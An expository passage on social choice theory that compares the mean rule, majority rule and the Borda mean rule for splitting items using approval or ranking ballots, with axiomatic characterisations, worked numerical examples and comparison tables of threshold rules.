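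Without the restriction on outcomes, many other rules also satisfy the four axioms. One such rule sets the bar halfway between half the number of raters and the batch average. This bar is the same for every item, and it equals half the number of raters when every item is balanced. For a single rater it lies strictly between 0 and 1, and when groups merge, their bars add up. All four axioms therefore hold, as they do for any other fixed weighted average of the same two numbers. For the ten teachers, the midpoint is about 5.83, so this rule accepts all three students.

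A broader form of cancellation could replace the restriction on outcomes. For rankings, the usual axiom requires a complete tie whenever all the majority margins are zero, as in *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026). On binary ballots, the margins are all zero when every item has the same number of approvals, whatever that number is. Bubboloni and Gori show that this matches the cancellation axiom in Peter Fishburn's 1979 characterisation of approval voting, which also uses neutrality, consistency and faithfulness. With this version, the ballots of the three raters above must produce a complete tie, so majority rule violates the axiom. The proof then works even if the rule may accept or reject everything, because the axiom requires a tie when counts are equal. But anyone who thinks that two approvals out of three should be enough to accept an item will dislike this axiom as much as the restriction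 on outcomes.

Replacing the restriction on outcomes with independence singles out majority rule. Independence means that the verdict on an item depends only on the marks for that item. If an item has more yes marks than no marks, we can pair each rater who marked no with one who marked yes. Cancellation and independence make the paired raters tie on the item, and faithfulness makes each remaining rater accept it. By consistency, the whole group accepts it. The same argument covers rejection. The mean rule and majority rule share the other four axioms, so the choice between them depends on whether a group wants a guaranteed split or independent verdicts.

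List (2006), in *Which worlds are possible?*, shows that a group cannot get both by choosing a better fixed bar. His raters judge which states of the world are possible, and neither they nor the group may answer "all" or "none". Ten teachers rating three students under the same constraint can cast up to 20 yes marks, enough to give every student at least 6, so a bar that never accepts all three must be 7 or higher. They can also cast as few as 10, with no student getting more than 4, so a bar that never rejects all three must be 4 or lower. List proves that when two or more raters judge three or more items, no fixed bar works if the rule may not return ties.

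One solution List discusses is to give up independence and choose the permitted outcome that matches the most individual marks. This amounts to majority rule, changed as little as possible to give a permitted outcome. For the counts 7, 7 and 6, it rejects student 3, as the mean rule does, but the two rules can differ in larger batches. Suppose ten raters each reject one of four items, and the counts are 9, 8, 7 and 6. The adjusted majority rule rejects only the last item, while the mean rule, with a bar of 7.5, rejects the last two.

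The repaired rule is neutral, faithful and cancellative, but it is not consistent. Under it, the original ten teachers reject student 3 and the six newcomers tie. When the two groups merge, student 1 has only 7 approvals out of 16, so majority rule no longer accepts everyone and needs no repair. Student 3 has 9 approvals and now passes. A group that wants to overrule as few majorities as possible may find this acceptable, since the only reason for rejecting student 3 has disappeared. Consistency is therefore more contestable than it appears without the restriction on outcomes.

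### When a ban on unanimous verdicts is reasonable

The ban suits the teachers because each ballot is a proposal for how to divide the class. Duddy and colleagues add that putting everyone in one group could minimise tension only if all the students had exactly the same ability, which is very unlikely. A teacher who thinks the whole class is excellent can still comply with the ban by saying who belongs in the upper half.

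The theorem does not suit a safety check, in which every response in a batch may be unsafe, because it excludes ballots that approve nothing. Suppose two of three raters judge all four responses to a dangerous request unsafe, while the third approves one. If a developer applies the mean rule anyway, the approval counts are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25, so the rule accepts a response that two thirds of the raters consider unsafe. Requiring those two raters to approve something would be worse, because they would have to misreport their opinions.

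Allowing all-no ballots also makes the theorem's assumptions contradictory. If a lone rater rejects everything, faithfulness requires the rule to reject everything, but the ban forbids it. Someone who considers such ballots legitimate will naturally drop the ban, but the axioms then exclude the mean rule, which violates faithfulness by returning a complete tie for the lone all-no ballot. Majority rule rejects every item in that case and satisfies all four axioms.

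Even where a split is the aim, the axioms place no other limit on how many items the rule accepts. In Duddy and colleagues' example of a hiring panel, four members judge 20 applicants. Three members approve five applicants each and the fourth approves four, with no overlap. Nineteen applicants therefore have one approval each, which is above the average of 0.95, so the mean rule accepts all nineteen for interview. If the fourth member also approves applicants 20 and 1, the average rises to 1.05, and only applicant 1, who now has two approvals, gets an interview. The fourth member wanted to invite more people but reduced the list from nineteen to one, and the mean rule satisfies every axiom in both cases.

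### Judgements that are logically linked

The same approach can be useful when a group judges statements as true or false and logic rules out some combinations of answers. Duddy and colleagues show that the mean rule always gives a coherent result if exactly two complete sets of judgements are impossible and those two differ on every statement. Splitting a class is an example, because the only impossible results are putting every student in the higher group and putting none there.

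The rule counts how many people accept each statement in one of the two impossible sets, then accepts the statements with above-average counts. Either set gives the same result. The average must not cover the statements and their negations together. Each person accepts exactly one of every such pair, so that average would always be half the group, and the procedure would become majority rule.

Ranking three options a, b and c without ties also fits the description. The statements "a is better than b", "b is better than c" and "c is better than a" cannot all be true or all be false, because either case would create a cycle. Suppose three people rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. The three statements have 3, 5 and 2 supporters, an average of 3.33, so the rule accepts only the second. The resulting ranking is b, a, c, although three of the five people prefer a to b. The Borda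 count gives the same ranking, and Duddy and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree when there are three options. Majority rule gives the ranking a, b, c, so the mean rule can overrule a majority even when the majority judgments are consistent.

The method no longer applies with four options. Six pairs allow 64 complete sets of judgements, but there are only 24 rankings, so 40 of those sets are impossible.

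The rule can also fail when only two sets are impossible, if they are not opposites. Suppose two people judge whether two vials came from the same bottle, whether the first is contaminated, and whether the second is. If contamination can come only from the bottle, two vials from the same bottle must both be contaminated or both be clean. This rules out two sets of answers, which agree that the bottle is the same but disagree about which vial is contaminated. Both people think the vials share a bottle, but one thinks both vials are contaminated and the other thinks both are clean. If the group applies the mean rule to the impossible set "same bottle, first contaminated, second clean", the statements have 2, 1 and 1 supporters, with an average of 1.33, so the rule accepts the first and rejects the other two. The group concludes that the vials share a bottle, the first is clean and the second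 is contaminated, which is the other impossible set.

To cover more cases, Duddy and colleagues propose infeasibility scoring. It scores each of a person's judgements by how many of their other judgements they would have to reverse before this one was the only obstacle to a coherent position. The group then adopts the coherent set of judgements with the highest total score. When a teacher approves two of three students, each yes scores 1 and the no scores 2, the same sizes as in the symmetric Borda count. The method gives the same verdicts as the mean rule wherever exactly two opposite sets are impossible, and the same results as the Borda count for rankings of any length. It does not work for logically independent statements, because reversing judgements about them never produces a contradiction, but it isn't needed there because majority rule always gives a coherent result.

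## Reinforcement and the quasi-Condorcet property when raters give rankings

Raters often compare items instead of marking each one. Teachers may rank a class, and the people whose judgements train a reward model often say only which of two responses is better. A ranking shows which items a rater prefers, but not which ones the rater considers good enough to accept. Majority rule requires a yes or no on each item, so a group with only rankings has to use comparisons between items to decide which to accept. The Borda mean rule does this, and Brandl and Peters prove that it is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, faithfulness, reinforcement and the quasi-Condorcet property.

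### From margins to a split

The rule accepts items with a positive symmetric Borda score, rejects those with a negative one, and allows either decision for items with a score of zero. In an example from Brandl and Peters, three raters rank five items as a, b, c, d, e; a, b, d, e, c; and a, b, e, c, d. Each row below gives an item's margins over the items in the columns, and these margins add up to its Borda score.

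| | a | b | c | d | e | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| b | −3 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| c | −3 | −3 | – | 1 | −1 | −6 |
| d | −3 | −3 | −1 | – | 1 | −6 |
| e | −3 | −3 | 1 | −1 | – | −6 |

The rule accepts a and b and rejects the rest. Every rater prefers a to b, so a method for picking winners would return a alone, but b is still much closer to the top than the other three. The majorities among c, d and e form a cycle, which has no effect on the scores because each wins once and loses once.

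A *Condorcet winner* is an item that beats every other item by a majority. All its margins are positive, so its score is positive and the Borda mean rule always accepts it. The rule likewise always rejects a *Condorcet loser*, an item that loses to every other item, because its score is negative.

The split a, b | c accepts a and b and rejects c. If two raters rank three items x, y, z, a third ranks them x, z, y, and a fourth ranks them y, x, z, then x beats y by 2 and z by 4, and y beats z by 2. Adding each item's margins gives x a score of 6, y a score of 0 and z a score of −6. The Borda mean rule returns both x, y | z and x | y, z, because an item with a score of zero can go on either side. Each further item at zero doubles the number of splits. Accepting everything and rejecting everything count as the same outcome, complete indifference, because neither separates any items. The rule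 returns that outcome only when every score is zero, and it then returns every other split too.

Zwicker points out that the Borda mean rule and approval voting are the same procedure with ballots and outcomes exchanged. Both maximise pairwise agreement, but approval voting turns splits into a ranking, while the Borda mean rule does the reverse.

### What one rater's ranking settles

Neutrality means the same as it did for yes-or-no ballots, but faithfulness is weaker. It requires only that, when there is a single rater, the outcome never accepts an item while rejecting one the rater prefers to it. If the rater ranks the items a, b, c, d, the rule cannot accept a and d while rejecting b and c, but it can divide the ranking after the first, second or third item, or leave it undivided.

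With a yes-or-no ballot, faithfulness required the outcome to copy the rater's own line between good and bad, but a ranking has no such line. The Borda mean rule puts it in the middle, because the scores for a single ranking of four items are 3, 1, −1 and −3. A teacher who thinks that only student a belongs in the advanced group cannot express this in a ranking, and the rule puts student b there too. Brandl and Peters call faithfulness a weak axiom, and it does not favour the middle over any other place, so the other axioms have to determine where the line goes.

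### Reinforcement applies to whole splits

Suppose two separate groups of raters each choose one or more splits. *Reinforcement* requires that if both groups chose some of the same splits, the merged group chooses exactly those.

Rules that add up scores for whole outcomes satisfy reinforcement. If a split has the highest agreement score in both groups, it also has the highest total, and any other split with that total must tie with it in both groups. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) proves the same result for every scoring rule in judgement aggregation, the study of how groups combine answers to linked questions.

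The consistency axiom in the 2016 theorem for yes-or-no ballots applies to one item at a time, and neither it nor reinforcement implies the other. A rule can satisfy reinforcement and break consistency. Suppose two raters submit a, b, c and a third submits b, a, c. Their Borda scores for a, b and c are 4, 2 and −6. In a second group, two raters submit c, b, a and one submits b, c, a, so the scores are −6, 2 and 4. The merged scores are −2, 4 and −2.

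A rule that accepts only the item with the highest Borda score returns a | b, c for the first group, c | a, b for the second, and b | a, c for all six raters together. Both groups reject b but the merged group accepts it, which violates consistency. The rule does not violate reinforcement here, because the two groups have no split in common. The Borda mean rule accepts b in both groups and in the merged group. The groups again choose different splits, a, b | c and b, c | a, so reinforcement does not require the merged group to accept b, even though both groups do.

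Conversely, a rule can satisfy item-by-item consistency but fail reinforcement, because item-by-item consistency does not cover two groups that both tie on an item. One such rule follows the Borda mean rule but accepts items that score zero whenever there are at least two raters. If one rater submits the ranking x, y, z, the rule ties on y and returns both x, y | z and x | y, z. If a second rater submits the same ranking, reinforcement requires both splits again, but the rule returns only the first. In the yes-or-no theorem, cancellation covers this case.

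Two groups that disagree about only one item out of fifty may have no split in common, so in practice reinforcement rarely applies to groups that reach firm verdicts. It matters most when one group ties completely. That group's outcome includes every split, so reinforcement requires that adding it to another group leave the other group's outcome unchanged. The proof uses this repeatedly.

### Items that tie with everything

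Brandl and Peters call an item a dummy if its majority margin against every other item is zero. Under the *quasi-Condorcet property*, if a rule returns a split, it must also return every split obtained by moving dummies to the other side.

They illustrate the quasi-Condorcet property with two raters, one who ranks the alternatives x, y, z, w and one who ranks them w, z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so that margin is 2. They disagree about every other pair, so the other margins are zero and z and w are dummies. If the rule returns x, z, w | y, it must also return x | y, z, w; x, z | y, w; and x, w | y, z. The Borda scores of x, y, z and w are 2, −2, 0 and 0, so the Borda mean rule returns exactly these four splits.

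The idea is that the raters have given no relevant information about where a dummy belongs. If x is accepted and y is rejected, a dummy z ties with both, so there is as much reason to accept z as to reject it. *Cancellation*, in the form used for rankings, is the special case in which every item is a dummy, and the rule must then return every split.

Brandl and Peters call this the least intuitive of their axioms and hope that someone will find a better one. One difficulty is that the axiom ignores information that the rankings contain about dummies. It treats w and z alike, although one rater puts w first and the other puts it last, while both put z near the middle. A teacher might want to discuss a student who divides the staff as w does. Few items tie exactly with every other, so the axiom rarely applies, which makes it hard to judge what accepting it commits one to.

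The axiom therefore prevents a rule from preferring groups of a particular size. For example, a rule for four items could maximise the agreement score after raising the score of every two-against-two split by 10%. In the two-rater example, all four splits have an agreement score of 2, and the bonus raises x, z | y, w and x, w | y, z to 2.2. The rule returns only those two, so the dummies can no longer move freely. A school with two classrooms of equal size might want this bonus and would then have to reject the axiom. If it needs classes of a fixed size, it can maximise agreement among splits of that size alone, which means accepting the items with the highest Borda scores until the places run out.

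Brandl and Peters leave open whether cancellation and *reversal symmetry* could together replace the quasi-Condorcet property. Reversal symmetry requires the accepted and rejected items to trade places when every rater reverses their ranking. Brandl and Peters consider it natural for splitting tasks but do not assume it, since it follows from their four axioms. The rule with the bonus shows that the replacement fails for four items. It satisfies reversal symmetry because a two-against-two split is still two against two when its sides trade places, and cancellation because a bonus on a score of zero is zero. It is also neutral, it satisfies reinforcement because it adds up scores for whole splits, and it is faithful because it always accepts the items with the highest Borda scores.

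Their other suggestion is to combine cancellation with a requirement to accept Condorcet winners and reject Condorcet losers. The rule with the bonus is not a counterexample to this, because it can reject a Condorcet winner. Suppose four items have scores of 101, 99, 3 and −203, and the item with a score of 3 beats each of the others by one vote. Accepting the top two items gives a total of 200, or 220 with the bonus, while accepting the top three gives only 203, so the rule rejects the Condorcet winner.

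Procedures that eliminate items in rounds need a rule for whether an item at zero stays. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* gives separate axioms for such items, Dummy Retention and Dummy Exclusion. These help to distinguish a version of Nanson's rule that removes only items below the average from one that also removes items exactly at the average.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem holds for rankings with or without ties, and for ballots that sort items into a fixed number of levels, three or more. It holds because these ballots can produce a wide enough range of majority margins. With full rankings, a suitable group of raters can produce any set of whole-number margins that are all even or all odd.

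The proof first shows that the outcome depends only on the margins. It takes two groups with the same margins and adds a third whose members reverse the first group's rankings. The third group's margins cancel those of either other group, so by cancellation the rule returns every split for the first and third groups combined, and also for the second and third combined. By reinforcement, merging all three groups must then give the first group's outcome. It must also give the second group's outcome for the same reason, so the two outcomes are identical. Brandl and Peters use a longer version of this argument, adapted from Young, that also covers other kinds of ballot.

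Reinforcement also implies that copying every rater the same number of times leaves the outcome unchanged, so multiplying or dividing all the margins by the same number doesn't change it either. The proof relies on this scaling because its next step can produce fractions.

That step divides the margins into a Borda part and a cyclic part. In the Borda part, every margin is the difference between two items' Borda scores, divided by the number of items. Suppose the four raters who gave x, y and z scores of 6, 0 and −6 are joined by three more, who submit x, y, z, then y, z, x, and then z, x, y. The seven raters produce these margins:

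| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven raters | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Part from Borda scores | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cyclic part | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the cyclic part, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by 1. The two parts are orthogonal, so multiplying their margins pair by pair and adding the results gives zero: 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0. This always happens because the differences between scores add up to zero around any cycle. No nonzero set of margins can therefore belong to both parts, so the separation is unique. For k items there are k(k − 1)/2 margins, but the Borda part depends on only k − 1 independent numbers. With ten items, the Borda part has 9 independent numbers and the cyclic part has 36.

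The axioms imply that cycles cannot affect the outcome. Suppose the only non-zero margins form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. Any split the rule returns has only two sides, so it puts at least two of these items, say x and y, on the same side. Exchanging the names of x and y reverses the cycle but leaves this split unchanged, so by neutrality the rule also returns it for the reversed cycle. The margins of the two cycles sum to zero, so cancellation requires the rule to return every split for the combined rankings. Since the outcomes for the two cycles overlap, reinforcement makes the combined outcome their intersection, so the rule must return every split for each cycle. Any cyclic part is a sum of such three-item cycles, so adding or removing it doesn't change the outcome.

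This argument depends on the outcome having only two levels. In a full ranking, x, y and z have three different places, so exchanging x and y always changes the ranking. In 1978, Young and Levenglick used the same four axioms to characterise Kemeny's rule for choosing a ranking. Kemeny's rule responds to cycles, whereas the rule that these axioms give for choosing a split ignores them.

The quasi-Condorcet property becomes much stronger when the rule depends only on Borda scores. In the four-rater example, y scores zero but is not a dummy, since it loses to x by 2 and beats z by 2. However, x, y and z would have the same scores if x beat z by 6 and y tied with both, and then y would be a dummy. The rule must treat the two cases alike, so every item with a score of zero can be either accepted or rejected.

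We still need to determine what the rule does with items whose scores are not zero. We consider the case where x has a positive score, z has the equal and opposite negative score, and every other item has a score of zero. If the rule returns a split with x and z on the same side, exchanging their names gives the opposite margins and the same split, so the rule must tie completely, as with a cycle. If it returns some splits that accept x and reject z and others that do the reverse, the same exchange again leads to a complete tie. Otherwise, the rule either always accepts x and rejects z or always does the opposite, and in both cases the other items may be on either side.

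Every set of scores is a sum of such cases. For example, the scores 12, 6, −6, −6 and −6 for items a to e are the sum of three: a at 6 and c at −6, a at 6 and d at −6, and b at 6 and e at −6. If the rule accepts the higher item in each pair and rejects the lower, only a, b | c, d, e satisfies all three conditions, so by reinforcement the rule must return only that split. By neutrality, the rule treats every pair the same way, so the only possible rules are the Borda mean rule, its reverse, and the rule that always returns every split. The last two can accept a lone rater's least favourite item and reject the favourite, which faithfulness forbids.

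### What happens without each axiom

Brandl and Peters show that all four axioms are necessary by giving rules that break only one.

| Axiom broken | Rule |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | Double the margin between two particular items, then apply the Borda mean rule |
| Reinforcement | Reduce every margin to a win, a loss or a tie, then apply the Borda mean rule |
| Faithfulness | Reverse the Borda mean rule's splits, or always return every split |
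| Quasi-Condorcet property | Accept only the item with the highest Borda score, or return every split if all scores are zero |

The rule in the last row returns one split for each item that ties for the highest score. It also violates reversal symmetry. For the group with scores of 4, 2 and −6, it returns a | b, c. If those raters reverse their rankings, it returns c | a, b, but reversal symmetry requires b, c | a.

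The *Copeland mean rule* violates reinforcement. An item's Copeland score here is the number of items it beats by a majority, of whatever size, minus the number that beat it. Suppose six raters form a balanced cycle: two submit the ranking x, y, z, two submit y, z, x, and two submit z, x, y. Every item has one win and one loss, so the rule returns every split. A seventh rater, who submits x, y, z, would alone produce x, y | z and x | y, z. Reinforcement therefore requires exactly those two splits for all seven raters. But x now beats y by 5 votes to 2, y beats z by 5 to 2, and z beats x by 4 to 3. Every item again has one win and one loss, so the Copeland mean rule still returns every split. The Borda scores of x, y and z are 2, 0 and −2, so the Borda mean rule returns the two required splits.

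*Beyond Electing and Ranking* (Lang, Monnot and colleagues, 2017) derives the Copeland mean rule from agreement with the majority's pairwise preferences. It defines agreement as the number of accepted–rejected pairs in which a majority prefers the accepted item, but maximising that number does not produce the rule. In the paper's five-item example, two of the splits listed as optimal have 4 and 5 agreements. The rule maximises agreements minus disagreements, which is 4 for both splits because the second has one disagreement. This is the same as minimising the number of pairs on which the split and the majority relation differ, which is how Brandl and Peters describe the rule.

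### The case against discarding cycles

Condorcet's followers hold that a group should respect majority preferences between pairs of items, so they may object to a theorem that discards a large part of those preferences. The objection is weak when the majorities form an open cycle. In the seven-rater example, any split that separates the items must overrule at least one majority. The two splits that the Borda mean rule returns overrule only the narrowest majority, the 4 to 3 preference for z over x.

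The objection is much stronger when the majorities form a clear order. Suppose three raters submit the ranking w, x, y, z and two submit y, z, w, x. The majority preferences match the first ranking, so the natural way to split the alternatives is to accept those above some point in that ranking and reject the rest. But the Borda scores of w, x, y and z are 7, −3, 3 and −7, so the Borda mean rule accepts w and y and rejects x and z, even though three of the five raters submitted the same ranking, which places x above y.

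Item x beats y by 1 vote. This margin is the sum of a Borda part, −1.5, and a cyclic part, +2.5, which comes from a cycle in which w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w. Discarding the cyclic part reverses the majority preference between x and y. But no cycle is visible in the group's preferences, and no rater expressed one. A critic can reasonably say that the decomposition is arithmetic, while the raters reported the preference for x over y.

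The rule's best defence is that it separates the pairs on which the raters agree most. All five prefer w to x and y to z. The split w, y | x, z respects both preferences and has an agreement score of 10. The split w, x | y, z keeps each of those pairs together and scores only 4, from four majorities of one vote each. If wide margins indicate large differences in quality, the first split makes each group more even in quality. If a majority of one should settle a pair as firmly as a unanimous vote, the Copeland mean rule fits better, and it accepts w and x.

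The choice also depends on how strongly the group values reinforcement. Any rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and cancellation ignores cycles, so it can return w, x | y, z for the five raters only if it returns the same result for every group with the same Borda scores. Some of those groups have rankings with no cyclic part, and in these a majority prefers y to x. A rule that accepts w and x because most of the five raters prefer x to y would therefore overrule the majority in those groups. Anyone who wants to follow the majority in both cases has to give up one of the three axioms, most likely reinforcement.

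This trade-off is older and more severe in elections for a single winner. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) traces it to Young and Levenglick, whose work leads to a proof with 13 voters that no rule can both satisfy reinforcement and always elect a Condorcet winner. The paper shows that the conflict remains with fewer voters. Nine are enough if the rule must treat all voters equally and all candidates equally. Suppose six voters form a balanced cycle, where two rank the candidates y, x, z, two rank them x, z, y, and two rank them z, y, x. All three candidates must win. In a second group, two voters submit x, y, z and one submits y, x, z, so x is the Condorcet winner. Reinforcement requires x to be the only winner when the groups merge, but y is now the Condorcet winner, beating both x and z by 5 votes to 4.

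Splits avoid this particular conflict because they can accept more than one item. The merged scores of x, y and z are 4, 2 and −6, so the Borda mean rule accepts both x and y, as it did for the second group alone. Rules that output rankings can also satisfy both principles. Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, notes that Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement when the outcomes are rankings but not when they are sets of winners. The Borda count satisfies reinforcement in both cases but does not always elect the Condorcet winner.

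Nanson's rule, which repeats the cut at the average Borda score, always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, because that alternative's score is above average in every round. But *Recursive Borda Aggregation* shows that no rule in its family of repeated Borda eliminations fully satisfies the consistency axiom for rankings. Duddy and colleagues name Donald Saari as the most prominent advocate of the opposite view, that the Borda count is the best way to resolve majority cycles.

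### Why the theorem does not cover yes-or-no ballots

On yes-or-no ballots, the margin between two items is the difference between their approval counts. If one item is a dummy, meaning that it ties with every other, then all the items have the same count and every item is a dummy. The quasi-Condorcet property therefore requires nothing beyond cancellation.

This removes the step that determined where zero-score items may go. With rankings, x can beat z while every other item ties with both. This cannot happen with approval counts, because an item can tie with both x and z only if x and z have equal counts. Yes-or-no ballots also cannot produce cycles. Brandl and Peters conclude that their proof does not work for such ballots.

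The four axioms no longer single out the mean rule. The rule that accepts only an item with the highest Borda score now satisfies all of them, because the only axiom it violated before was the quasi-Condorcet property. This rule is approval voting in a different form. If a lone rater approves items 1 and 2 out of three, it returns 1 | 2, 3 and 2 | 1, 3. Both are faithful in the weak sense, since neither accepts item 3 while rejecting an item the rater prefers to it.

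For four items, the mean rule and the rule with a 10% bonus for two-against-two splits both satisfy neutrality, reinforcement, cancellation and reversal symmetry, and both copy a lone rater's ballot, as the 2016 theorem requires. The two rules can still give different outcomes. Suppose ten raters give the items 10, 3, 1 and 0 approvals. The average is 3.5, so the mean rule accepts only the first item, with an agreement score of 26. Accepting the first two items scores 24, which the bonus raises to 26.4, so the other rule also accepts the item with 3 approvals.

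Brandl and Peters said that a characterisation of the mean rule based on reinforcement would be interesting. No such result appears to have been published since. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (August 2026) cites the 2016 and 2019 theorems in its survey of related work but mentions no successor for yes-or-no ballots.

One way to obtain such a theorem is to require that any item with exactly the average number of approvals may go on either side. Yes-or-no ballots can produce the cases needed at the end of the proof. For example, if one rater approves only x and another approves everything except z, then x gets two approvals, z gets none and every other item gets one. With the new requirement, the rest of the proof works as it does for rankings. Only the mean rule, its reverse and the complete tie remain, and faithfulness then rules out the last two. But the new axiom mentions the average, so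 someone who doubts that the average is the right cutoff has no reason to accept it. The theorem still needs an axiom that rules out preferences about group size without assuming where the cutoff should be.

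## Where to set the bar: the mean rule against other thresholds

Any sensible rule for yes-or-no ballots accepts items in order from most to least approved, so choosing a rule means choosing where to stop. The mean rule stops at the batch average, which can change when the batch or the ballots change.

### When the batch changes

Suppose ten raters give three items 9, 6 and 3 approvals. The average is 6, so the mean rule ties on the middle item. If the batch gains two items that nobody approves, the average drops to 3.6 and the rule accepts the middle item. If the batch instead gains two items that everybody approves, the average rises to 7.6 and the rule rejects it. Majority rule accepts the middle item in all three cases because the same six of the ten raters approve it each time.

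Whoever assembles the batch can therefore decide many of the verdicts. Adding m unapproved items to a batch of k items with Y approvals in total lowers the average to Y/(k + m). Four such items lower the average to 18/7, or about 2.57, so the item with 3 approvals passes. Adding ten unanimously approved items instead raises the average to 118/13, or about 9.08, so the item with 9 approvals fails. With enough additions, any item with at least one yes can pass and any item with at least one no can fail. Additions can't change the verdict on an item when all raters agree, because the mean rule never rejects an item that everybody approves or accepts one that nobody approves.

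Copies of existing items also move the bar. If the item with 9 approvals appears twice, the average is 6.75 and the item with 6 approvals fails. If the item with 3 approvals appears twice, the average is 5.25 and the item with 6 passes. Removing rejected items can also change which items pass. With counts of 9, 6, 3 and 3, the rule accepts the first two items, but if it is applied again to just those two, the average is 7.5 and the item with 6 approvals fails.

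How bad this is depends on how the batch was formed. A school wants to divide a given list of students, which is a reason to use a relative bar. A conference that assigns papers to reviewers in batches has no comparable reason, because a decent paper would fail in a strong batch and pass in a weak one.

Large batches reduce the problem. With ten raters, adding one item to a batch of 100 moves the average by less than 0.1 approvals. If the batches are also random samples from the same pool, their averages will be close to the pool's average, and the mean rule will behave almost like a fixed threshold. A shift that small can still change many decisions if the average crosses a count that many items share.

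### When a few marks change

This happens in the hiring example from Duddy and colleagues. The mean rule invites 19 of the 20 applicants because each of them has one approval and the average is 0.95. If the fourth panel member, D, approves applicants 1 and 20 as well as 16 to 19, the average rises to 1.05, and the rule invites only applicant 1, who now has two approvals.

Duddy and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the panel, which cares about group size, and minimising tension, which gives size only a secondary role. The change is especially large because so many applicants share the same count. Four raters can produce only five different counts, from 0 to 4, so at least four of the 20 applicants must share one, and here nineteen do. When the bar crosses a shared count, the verdicts on all applicants with that count change together. The risk of a large change is therefore greatest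 when a few raters judge many items.

Duddy and colleagues suggest a method they consider better: the panel averages the number of applicants each member approves, rounds to the nearest whole number, and invites that many applicants, starting with the most approved. The original ballots approve 4.75 applicants on average and the changed ballots 5.25, so the panel invites five people in both cases.

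This sets the length of the list without settling who is on it. With the original ballots, nineteen applicants tie for five places. After D's change, applicant 1 is ahead and nineteen others tie for the remaining four. The panel has to fill nearly all the places by tie-breaking, because its members agree on almost nobody. A panel in this position would do better to discuss the applicants again than to look for a better rule.

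Duddy and colleagues mention two other remedies: fixing the number of interviews in advance and requiring each member to approve exactly that many applicants. The second would also keep the mean rule's threshold constant. If four members each approve five of 20 applicants, they give 20 approvals in total, so the average is always 1 and an applicant needs at least two approvals to be above it.

The other remedy is a restricted mean rule, which minimises tension among the splits that accept exactly five applicants. Duddy and colleagues leave this rule to future research. If the split must also respect the order of approval, the rule accepts the top five. Without that condition, it would give an absurd result for the original ballots, because inviting applicant 20, whom nobody approved, along with four of the others leaves a tension of 4, while inviting five applicants with one approval each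 leaves a tension of 14.

### What a strategic rater would do

Under the mean rule, a rater who approves *a* of the *k* items raises each approved item by 1 − *a*/*k* relative to the average and lowers every other item by *a*/*k*. A rater therefore helps an item most by approving it alone (*a* = 1) and harms it most by approving every other item (*a* = *k* − 1).

For example, suppose nine raters have judged ten items and cast 47 approvals, of which item x received 4. The tenth rater likes x and four other items. An honest ballot gives x 5 approvals but raises the average per item to 5.2, so x fails. If the rater approves only x, the average is 4.8 and x passes.

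Suppose the first nine raters cast 46 approvals, of which x received 5, and the tenth rater likes three items but not x. If the tenth rater votes honestly, the average is 4.9 approvals per item, so x passes with 5. If the rater instead approves all nine other items, the average rises to 5.5 and x fails.

Under the mean rule, a voter who cares only about x does best to approve x alone, regardless of how the others vote, because each approval withheld from another item lowers the bar by 1/k. Majority rule gives no advantage to approving x alone, since a yes for x has the same effect whatever else is on the ballot. A rule that accepts a fixed number of items does reward it, but approvals of other items matter only if they change which items finish ahead of x.

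Raters who care about all the verdicts have less reason to misreport. Suppose a rater likes s of the k items and wants to push those up and the others down, giving every item equal weight. Approving a liked item raises its count by 1 and the average by 1/k. The higher average hurts the s liked items and helps against the other k − s, so the total gain is

1 − s/k + (k − s)/k = 2(1 − s/k).

This is positive unless the rater likes everything. The same calculation for a disliked item gives −2s/k, a loss. The honest ballot therefore gives the most total push, and a teacher who wants the whole class sorted well has little reason to vote differently unless they know which verdicts are close.

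A rater who does know can still gain by withholding approvals. Suppose D really thinks applicants 1 and 16 to 20 deserve an interview. If D approves all six, only applicant 1 gets an invitation. If D leaves out applicants 1 and 20, five of the six get invitations, but so do fourteen people whom D does not support.

### Other places to stop

*Approval-Based Shortlisting*, by Martin Lackner and Jan Maly, compares several rules on a batch in which ten raters give eight items 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3 and 0 approvals. The table adds the mean rule and the method based on average ballot size.

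| Rule | Where it stops | Items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | After the items with the highest count | 2 |
| First majority | Once the accepted items hold more than half of all approvals | 3 |
| First gap of two | At the first drop of at least 2 approvals | 4 |
| Mean rule | At the average, 6.125 | 4 |
| Majority rule | At half the raters | 5 |
| Largest gap | At the largest drop, or the first of them if several are equal | 5 |
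| Average ballot size | After five items, because raters approve 4.9 on average | 5 |
| Next two | After the first item with more approvals than the next two combined | 7 |

All these answers respect the order of approval, so a group needs other grounds to choose between them. The next table compares six rules on properties that follow from their definitions. Its entries hold when every ballot contains at least one yes and one no, the approval counts are not all equal, and a fixed order breaks ties where a rule needs one.

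| Rule | Only an item's own marks matter | Always splits the batch | Copies a lone rater | Consistent when groups merge | Most verdicts one mark can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Fixed quota, such as 75% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Mean rule | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many |
| Fixed number, such as the top five | No | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Largest gap | No | Yes | Yes | No | Many |
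| Average ballot size | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |

Only the mean rule in the table both guarantees a split and is consistent. To see how the others fail, suppose one group of ten raters gives items a, x and b 10, 5 and 4 approvals, and a second group of ten gives them 4, 5 and 10. A rule that accepts the top two items accepts x in each group but rejects it when the groups are merged, because the merged counts are 14, 10 and 14. The method based on ballot size makes the same choices, because the average ballot contains 1.9 approvals in each group and in the merged group.

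Suppose four items receive 10, 7, 3 and 3 approvals from one group and 10, 7, 6 and 1 from another. The largest-gap rule accepts the second item in both groups. When the groups are merged, the counts are 20, 14, 9 and 4. The largest drop now comes after the first item, so the rule rejects the second.

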